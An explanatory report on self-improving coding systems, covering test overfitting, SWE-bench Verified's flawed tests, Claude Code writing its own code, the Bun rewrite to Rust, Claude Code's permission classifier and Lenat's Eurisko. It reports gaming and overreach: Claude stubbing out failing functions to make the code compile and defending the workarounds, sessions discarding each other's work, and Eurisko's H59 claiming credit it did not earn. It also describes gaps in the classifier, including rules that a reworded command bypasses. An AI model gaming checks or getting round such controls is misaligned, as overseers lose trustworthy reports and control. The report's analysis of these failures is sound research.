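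Most candidates were false alarms, so the team added two kinds of automatic assessment. One looks for fixed patterns, such as a test that requires a function to run exactly three times, which is probably tied too closely to the old code. It also treats a change in behaviour as more suspicious if the engineer meant only to tidy the code, since tidying shouldn't affect behaviour. The other uses several language models to judge whether the failure looks like an unexpected bug. Discarding the lowest-scoring candidates reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%.

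Becker and colleagues report that the language models were over 98% accurate when they labelled a candidate a false alarm. They warn against giving this figure much weight, because almost all the candidates were false alarms and a program that labelled every candidate a false alarm would also score very highly. The researchers believe the filter lost no real bugs but don't claim to have proved it.

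In September and October 2025 the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious candidates. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. (One passage of the paper gives seven, but the reported rate of 19.5% matches eight out of 41.) The sample is small and comes from changes already selected as risky, so it can't be used to estimate how many bugs the system would find elsewhere. The results also don't show how many bugs it missed.

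About four in five of these messages were false alarms. Harman and colleagues had earlier suggested aiming for no more than one in five, because engineers stop using tools that waste their time. Becker and colleagues could tolerate more because engineers could usually dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. They described the change in behaviour to engineers, such as an expression that used to be true and is now false, and asked whether it was expected, instead of starting with a test to read.

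The system detects changes in behaviour by comparing the new code with the old version, and the engineer decides whether each change was intended. This works well for catching accidental side effects, but less well when the engineer has misunderstood the requirement, because they will then confirm the wrong behaviour as expected.

### When one model writes both the change and its tests

A model that misreads a request may repeat the misreading in its tests. Suppose someone asks a model for "free delivery on orders over £50" and means to include orders of exactly £50. The model writes code that charges for delivery on a £50 order and a test that expects the charge. The test passes, and asking for ten more tests may produce ten that make the same assumption.

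None of Meta's four papers on test generation measures how often this happens, but their methods suggest several partial remedies. One is to get the right answer from a source other than the model. In ACH, a single language model plants the faults and writes the tests, but each test has to pass on the existing code and fail on the faulty version when ACH runs it. The model's confidence in a useless test can't get it accepted. However, this check relies on existing code that somebody trusts, so it doesn't help with a new rule.

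Another remedy is to use different models. Becker and colleagues collected judgements from models made by Meta, Google and Anthropic, partly to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Their automatic assessments often disagreed with one another. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the methods pick up different information, since the scores also differed between changes that human reviewers had accepted and changes they hadn't. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, and they would all be given the same ambiguous request, so they could still share some mistakes.

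A company can also write the tests before the code, from the requirement alone, and keep them hidden from the model that writes the change. This stops the model from fitting its code to particular tests. It doesn't fix a wrong requirement, and if the same model writes both the tests and the code, it may misread the request the same way both times. For the delivery rule, the most useful check might be to show the person who asked for it a few results, such as "an order of exactly £50 pays £4", and ask whether that is what they meant.

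### Accepting wrong code and rejecting right code

Automatic program repair gave early evidence of how much wrong code can pass tests. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined patches from GenProg, the program that "repaired" a sorting routine by making it return an empty list, and from two similar systems. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 faults, but Qi and colleagues found correct fixes for only two. Many of the patches produced wrong outputs on the tests used to select them, but were accepted because the scripts that ran those tests were faulty.

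Most of the patches were equivalent to deleting part of the program. To see how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems. Researchers call a patch overfitted when it passes the available tests without fixing the underlying fault. Adding tests for the missing behaviour would catch a particular deletion, but the repair program could then find another gap in the tests.

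The opposite error appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real faults from open-source Python projects to measure how well AI systems write code. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix. Its patch must then pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, one set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other should pass both before and after the fix, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

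In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, requiring particular details of the original fix and rejecting other solutions that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the description hadn't asked for.

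A narrow test might call a helper function by the name the original programmer gave it, so a model can fix the fault and still fail because it named the helper differently or didn't use one. OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, the 82 flawed ones are about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI had already checked the benchmark in 2024, when it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

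If a system uses tests to decide which changes to itself to keep, tests that accept wrong code let it keep a faulty change, and it may build later changes on top of it. Tests that reject correct code make it lose a useful change, and it may come to favour versions that are good at guessing details such as the name of a helper function. Adding more tests can reduce the first error but make the second worse if the new tests are too narrow. An agent that selects its own modifications by benchmark score, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, is exposed to both errors.

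Reusing the same tests makes this harder to detect. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may use related coding problems to change an agent, to decide whether to keep the change, and to report how much the agent has improved. The agent's score can then rise because it has adapted to those particular problems. They recommend comparing the changed agent with an unchanged copy on held-out problems under the same conditions. For example, a delivery program that had only memorised the prices of the £20 and £80 baskets would fail when tested on one worth £35.

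## How Claude writes the next version of Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models. It is a scaffold, as defined earlier: it gives a model a task, lets it read and edit files and run commands, and passes the results back until the task is finished. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to work on its own source code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that it had written about 90% of its own code.

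A running copy of Claude Code edits the source code, and the edit takes effect once Anthropic releases a new version and somebody installs it. Unlike the Linux kernel, the running copy doesn't overwrite its own instructions. The new version can run the same model as the old one, so a release of Claude Code doesn't have to change any weights.

### How much of the code Claude writes

The published percentages differ partly because they count different things. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share above 80% in May, counting only lines merged into production, the code that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Claude's share of merged lines was in the low single digits before Claude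 Code's first release in February 2025.

The remaining share, under 20%, probably overstates how much code people still type, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the rest. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in how they look.

The share of lines Claude wrote also doesn't show who made the decisions. Suppose an engineer decides that Claude Code should ask before deleting a folder, and Claude writes all 200 lines of the change. Claude's share is 100%, even though the engineer chose the rule.

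### Who sets the task and who checks the result

According to Anthropic, people still set the goal but no longer have to specify how to reach it. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected it to take two or three days.

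An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer over old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. People had reviewed that code at the time, which suggests that the reviewer can catch bugs that people miss. The published result doesn't include how many false alarms it would have raised.

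Engineers direct and review the work, but Claude now produces code faster than they can read it. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck. This makes the acceptance rule harder to apply, and a company can respond by hiring more reviewers, letting changes wait, or leaving more of the checking to models.

Some of the evidence that Claude's code is good already comes from models. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude judged which sessions succeeded. It may overlook the same mistakes as the Claude that wrote the code. Anthropic also claims that Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as its engineers' code. That claim rests on staff opinion, and the staff don't all agree.

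Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in an investigation. Researchers found 129 moments in real sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with what the person had done. The best model in November 2025 suggested a better step than the person's 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

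These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest Claude can be useful when a researcher is stuck, but they don't show that it chooses better overall.

### Faster code and faster research

Claude's gains are largest when someone has set the goal and the way to check the result in advance. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training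 speedup, because it depends on how slow the starting code was.

In another experiment, Claude agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

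It is harder to say how much all this speeds up Anthropic as a whole. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has similar doubts about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from them.

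In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models produced these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released the same month, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent choosing experiments, waiting for results and reviewing. If Claude makes the writing eight times faster, the writing takes 5 hours and the project takes 65, so the whole project is only about one and a half times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the other 60 hours would remain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain why faster coding has moved the delay to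 review.

### Moving Bun to another programming language

The most detailed public account of Claude rewriting part of its own scaffold is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is the program that runs Claude Code's JavaScript on a user's computer, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He described the work two months later, disclosing that he works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

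Bun kept having bugs in how it managed memory. A program borrows blocks of memory and has to release each one exactly once. If it never releases a block, its memory use keeps growing, and if it releases one too early, it may later read data that has replaced the original contents. Zig leaves most of this work to the programmer. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

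Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner decided to translate it as literally as possible and improve the code later. That way, a reviewer could compare each new file with the old one, and Bun's existing tests could check the whole program. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version without being translated.

The work went roughly as follows:

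1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other Claude sessions then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections.
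3. When the translation was finished, none of it worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 Claude sessions fixed them in parallel. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600, but Sumner's figure is 16,000.)
4. Claude got the program to start, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
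5. After every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new version.

This took 11 days and about 50 workflows, with at most four running at once. On one version of Linux, the tests included 60,624 cases and almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He says the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody tried it that way, so the comparison depends on his judgement.

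One person couldn't have read every line. The change added just over a million, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant 64 lines a minute without sleep. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but he put much of his effort into checking whether the reviewing sessions were catching differences between the two versions and whether the translators were following the guide. When he found a recurring fault, he had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting each instance by hand.

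### What went wrong, and what caught it

The first attempt to translate every file went wrong after about two minutes. Many Claude sessions shared the same folders, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including that of other sessions. Sumner had Claude add an instruction forbidding those commands. Later, several tests used so much memory and disk space that he had the operating system limit their use, since asking the sessions to be careful wasn't enough. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

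When Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. The empty functions would have compiled even though they did nothing, much as an empty list passed GenProg's tests. Sumner told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

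The reviewing sessions saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately released the connection's memory. But the library closes connections a moment later, so it would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing session caught the fault by reading it.

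The old tests could also fail an improvement. One required Bun to report an error when it read a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version would have run out of working memory. The Rust version needed less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The test had rejected correct code, but recognizing this took a person or model that understood the test's purpose.

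The Rust version passed all the tests but still behaved differently from the Zig version in some cases. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a check that something is true) runs in every version of a program. The Rust command that Claude chose runs only in the version developers use for testing, and the compiler deletes it from the version users get. One assertion in Bun also added a file to a list, so deleting it broke live page updates for some users of the released version, while the testing version kept working.

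Two other regressions show how closely the old program defined the right answer:

- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, while the new one crashed. The fix was to ignore the byte again.
- Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048, with a comment promising to replace it later. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. There, they also ran into an old counting mistake that Claude had faithfully copied from the Zig version.

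On Mac and Linux, the old program would have written past the end of its memory without detecting it, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error.

Some benefits came only when the team went beyond translating the code. The forthcoming version fixes 128 bugs that can be reproduced in the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory by the end and the new one 609 MB. The team has since added a program that feeds random input to parts of Bun around the clock. It sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review.

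Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since Claude Code 2.1.181, released on 17 June 2026. Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked his installed copy of Claude Code and found the label "Bun v1.4.0", although the latest public release of Bun was v1.3.14. He also found the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. So a Claude model, working through Claude Code, rewrote the program that Claude Code runs on.

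### What an installed copy can change about itself

An engineer at Anthropic can change any part of Claude Code's source. A copy on a customer's computer has a smaller set of files that affect its behaviour, and Claude can write to some of them more freely than others. Anthropic's documentation lists "protected paths", files and folders with stricter rules for changes.

| File | What it does | On the protected list? |
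|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder | Gives Claude standing instructions | No |
| Memory notes | Record the user's corrections and preferences | No, normally exempt |
| Settings files in the .claude folder | Hold permission rules and other options | Yes |
| Mods that Claude writes | Add code to Claude Code | Yes |

The permission mode determines how Claude Code handles changes to protected files. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, whether or not the file is protected. In auto mode, Claude can edit ordinary files in the project folder without asking, while a second model, called the classifier, reviews changes to protected ones. A user can't skip this review by adding a settings rule that approves such changes in advance. Auto mode is now the default for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, so unless someone picks another mode, a model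 usually decides whether Claude may change its own settings. The bypassPermissions mode lets Claude change protected files without review, and Anthropic advises using it only on isolated machines.

Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, instructions in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. If Claude added "you may delete anything" to that file, the program's fixed rules would stay the same. The edit could still have some effect in auto mode, because the classifier reads CLAUDE.md when it reviews an action. Asking Claude in the chat to switch modes doesn't work, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

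Other rules also limit how far Claude can widen its own access. If Claude set a project's starting mode to bypassPermissions, the next session would start in Manual mode instead. Setting it to auto has no direct effect, but it makes Claude Code use its built-in default, now usually auto, instead of the mode the user chose for all projects. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from approving its own proposed changes to shared code, merging a change that no person has approved, or turning off the automatic tests. It also blocks Claude from typing into Claude Code's window, which it treats as an attempt by Claude to change its own permissions or oversight.

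These protections have gaps. The classifier is itself a Claude model by default, and Anthropic cautions that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. If a user says "don't push" in the chat, the classifier will block Claude from uploading code, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written rule lasts longer but can miss a command that is written differently. Anthropic explains that a rule blocking commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. For a firmer limit, the user can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files the commands can reach.

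### Who writes Claude's constitution

None of these files contains the model's weights, which stay on servers the user doesn't control. The values Anthropic tries to train into those weights come partly from a document it calls Claude's constitution. The version published in January 2026 lists Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, as the primary author and credits several Claude models for feedback on drafts. Claude has therefore had some part in writing the document that later Claude models learn from, but people at Anthropic decided what went into it and whether to train on it.

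Claude's suggestions for the constitution are harder to check than its changes to Bun, because people can't tell from the previous constitution whether a new sentence about, say, when to keep a secret is an improvement.

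## Eurisko, an early program that wrote its own rules

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, faced the difficulty of judging new rules. He had written AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that discovered mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. Heuristics usually help but guarantee nothing, and Lenat described them as "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). He wrote all of AM's heuristics himself. AM's successor, Eurisko, could write, edit and delete heuristics, including those it used to do so.

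### How AM reached prime numbers

George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections of objects. AM had 243 heuristics, according to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983). One was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was to make a concept more general if it had few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks and repeatedly carried out the one with the highest rating.

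Each concept contained a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of that concept. The test for a set of sets checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in that program, it had a test for a new concept, a list of lists. AM could then look for examples and for patterns in them.

Through edits like this, AM got from sets to numbers, and from combining sets to addition and multiplication. It had a heuristic for studying the inverse of any interesting operation, so it went from multiplying numbers to finding their divisors. The number 12 has six divisors, but 7 has only two, itself and 1. AM defined a concept for numbers like 7, which are the primes. Johnson attributes this step to a heuristic for finding extreme cases. Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko at MIT, attributes it in *Discovery Systems* (1987) to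 a different heuristic, which defined a new concept when two existing ones partly overlapped.

AM next restricted addition to primes and from the results proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. AM proposed such statements but didn't prove them.

Lenat didn't give AM the idea of a number, but one of its starting concepts, the "bag", made numbers easy to discover. A bag is a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Lenat later wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

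### Why AM ran dry

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat attributed the decline to his heuristics, which dealt with sets, while AM was now working on number theory. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose only slightly.

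Haase found a further cause in how AM had reached numbers. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and from it made a looser test for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every item with the letter T, so a list of three books and a list of three cars both became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

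CANONIZE never worked again because it could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, such as a change of order or an extra item, and its own output had too little structure for it to work on. According to Haase, a discovery program gets stuck if it can't use its new concepts to build further ones. More heuristics wouldn't fix that unless they could work on what AM had produced.

### Heuristics stored as objects

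Lenat wanted a program that could come up with the missing heuristics itself. AM could already modify concepts, so in 1976 he tried treating heuristics as a kind of concept. He wrote that the results were terrible until he changed how he stored the heuristics.

In Eurisko, every concept is an object with named slots, whether it is a prime number, a weapon in a game or a heuristic. A heuristic might have these slots:

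| Slot | What it holds |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick test of whether the heuristic might apply |
| IfTrulyRelevant | A slower test of whether it really applies |
| ThenDefineNewConcepts | Code that creates new objects |
| ThenConjecture | Code that proposes a pattern |
| Worth | A score from 0 to 1,000 |
| MyCreator | The person or heuristic that made this object |

A heuristic that edits slots can therefore edit another heuristic, or itself. Lenat didn't need a separate kind of rule for changing rules.

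Lenat also stored Eurisko's control loop as objects, because he wanted the program to improve the way it chose and carried out tasks. The control loop is part of what this report calls the improvement procedure. Lenat reported that Eurisko's changes to its control code always caused bugs, and blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Storing the loop as objects did help Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an infinite loop.

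### One rule generalised, tried and dropped

Lenat traced one attempt in detail. Eurisko had often used a heuristic labelled H12. Under another heuristic, an operation that has succeeded many times is worth trying to generalise, so Eurisko added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks and eventually reached it.

The quick test in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot joined its conditions with AND. Eurisko made a copy, H12′, that joined them with OR. If the original test had been "the concept has few examples and there is time to look for more", for instance, the new one would pass when either condition was true.

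H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it never turned out to be truly relevant any more often. The quick test didn't get noticeably faster either. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective (such as AND) in any slot.

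One failure wasn't enough to tell which of these rules was right, and most were probably too broad. Eurisko gave each rule only some chance of applying and recorded how it performed. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second permanently.

Eurisko could also make a general rule more specific. One of its heuristics was to replace a function with one that takes less computation and can often do the same job. In Lisp, EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, while the faster function EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. From examples, Eurisko found that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL, and it produced the new rule "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". It then made this kind of substitution in its own code. A few of the changes were improvements, but most introduced bugs, because two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but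 not EQ.

Worth scores recorded how such experiments turned out. The clearest example in Lenat's paper is the energy gun, a weapon from a war game, whose Worth started at 500. In simulated battles, enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, so ships that relied on them kept losing, and the score fell to 100. Eurisko also derived a rule from these losses, that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range probably isn't worth having in large numbers. The main problem was armour, not range, but Lenat still thought the rule was good.

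Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because a single trial may involve creating and testing a dozen concepts. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics. One was that a program that will use an inverse function even once should usually look for a fast way to compute it. But Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

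### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. Players in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 settings, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The game's rules fill several books, so Lenat could turn them into a simulator that determined which of two fleets would win. He entered 146 concepts by hand for this task, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships.

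Eurisko changed the fleet, fought simulated battles and compared the winners with the losers. It then wrote rules that would have favoured the winning design and tested them against past battles or in new ones. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time.

Most entrants in 1981 used about 20 ships with huge guns, which the game's designers had concluded was the best approach from their own computer model. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced Eurisko's fleet to 81 ships and the enemy's from 20 to 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

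Some of Eurisko's designs exploited oddities in the tournament's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew, at 100. After a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulation, Eurisko also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes that had little to do with real naval design, but he didn't count this as a fault because his aim was to win the tournament.

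The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. One of its heuristics from the first year recommended choosing a value near, but not at, an extreme. That heuristic led to a ship with almost no defences, which Lenat says filled a key role in the new fleet. The 1982 win is better evidence than the 1981 win that Eurisko had learned something general, because the old fleet no longer suited the rules.

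Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%. After roughly every 12 hours of running time, he read the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He wrote that the program had come up with all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them, but that "neither party could have won alone". Because Lenat helped decide which heuristics Eurisko kept, the tournaments can't show what it would have achieved without him.

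Some later retellings say that the 1982 fleet used much the same strategy as the first and won by destroying its own damaged ships. Lenat's paper doesn't mention this, and it describes most of the 1982 ships as very fast and completely unarmoured, the opposite of the year before. The story that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time has a contemporary source, but that source is Lenat himself, in his interview with Johnson.

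### Rules that gained worth without doing useful work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, they found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other heuristics' work. Johnson's article describes the same behavior, saying that the heuristic wrote its name in the MyCreator slots of the highest-scoring concepts.

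Eurisko generated many heuristics, and the scoring system rewarded H59 for what it happened to do. H59 didn't have to understand the scoring system or intend to cheat. Decades later, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, also gained scores it hadn't earned.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because Eurisko's heuristics could edit any of its code. If he had added a check on which heuristic had really made each discovery, a heuristic could have changed the check. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

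His paper doesn't list what the meta-level contained. Protecting the code that assigns credit would stop a heuristic from rewriting it, but the code would still have to be correct. If it accepted whatever names it found in the MyCreator slot, H59 could still fill in its own name without changing that code.

Lenat described a second fault that he thought even stranger. Eurisko produced a heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko deleted it before it had done much damage. In popular versions of the story it was the first heuristic deleted, but Lenat wrote only that it was "one of the first". Johnson mentions another kind of failure, in which a new heuristic kept triggering itself and put the program into an infinite loop.

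### Why small edits worked better in mathematics

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), argued that AM's success depended heavily on how it represented concepts. AM made simple edits to Lisp code, such as swapping one function for another or removing a condition. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts have very short Lisp definitions. A small change to one of these definitions often produces another meaningful concept, as when the set of sets became a list of lists.

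The length of a definition matters because the number of possible definitions grows quickly with length. In a language with 20 symbols, there would be 8,000 expressions of three symbols but about 10 trillion of ten. A program that makes changes without regard to their meaning has some chance of finding a useful short expression, but very little chance of finding a long one. Lenat saw this in AM too, where edits became less productive as definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

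Lenat's first heuristics each had one IF slot and one THEN slot, and some of these slots held more than a page of Lisp, so small edits seldom produced anything useful. He saw the same problem when Eurisko edited ordinary programs, which he compared to structures in an unstable balance, where a random change is more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

He therefore divided the code among many specialised slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing code there. As he added more slots, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Each slot also had a known purpose and format, which helped Eurisko select changes that were likely to make sense. Its edits now often produced useful heuristics. Eurisko also began to create new kinds of slots, roughly one for every seven heuristics it found.

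If this explanation is right, Eurisko's success depended heavily on Lenat's preparation. He had found a way to write heuristics so that small edits were usually meaningful, and he had to add new knowledge by hand for each subject. According to an encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the need for this knowledge led him to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve have language models propose the edits, so they depend less on random changes to short code.

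Lenat admitted that his reasoning was partly circular. He had worked out which conditions make a subject suitable for automated discovery by looking at where AM and Eurisko had succeeded, then used those conditions to explain their success. Only new experiments could test the explanation, for example by applying the same editing operations to two different representations of the same subject.

### The dispute over AM, and the recovered code

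Other researchers had trouble telling why AM succeeded. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. They used AM as an example of a wider fault in AI research, arguing that people built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave later researchers little to build on. The two accounts of how AM found prime numbers show why this matters, because someone who wanted to reuse the method would need to know which heuristic led to the discovery.

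Lenat and Brown's paper directly followed this criticism in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, but it wasn't only a reply, since they had already presented a version of their argument in 1983. It offered a reason why AM worked and why the same method failed on heuristics, which was the kind of theory Ritchie and Hanna wanted. It also gave AM's heuristics less of the credit. Lenat had written in 1983 that, on this view, AM's success looked more like a fluke. But an explanation from the program's own author couldn't replace a description exact enough for others to repeat the work.

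Researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his results. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase thought Lenat had done more than most AI researchers, who usually abandoned a project after a few striking examples. Haase's partial rebuild was the kind of follow-up Dietterich wanted. It supported Lenat's view that representation mattered, and it also identified the problem with CANONIZE.

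For decades, outsiders couldn't check much of this against the programs. Lenat kept Eurisko's code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame searched an archive of old Stanford files for names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. The files included both AM and Eurisko, along with some material for Traveller.

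Another programmer then got Eurisko running on a modern version of its original Lisp system, with almost no changes. *EURISKO*, the instructions published by seveno4, explains how to compile and start the program, but doesn't report that it has rediscovered any of Lenat's heuristics or designed a winning fleet. The code shows that Eurisko was a real program and can still run, but it hasn't yet shown how much Eurisko could do without help. Lenat did the Traveller work on Xerox computers, and his saved working copy there has probably been lost, so the Stanford files may not match the version that won. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment would also have to decide how to replace Lenat's choice each morning of which heuristics to keep.

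## AlphaEvolve and the search for new algorithms

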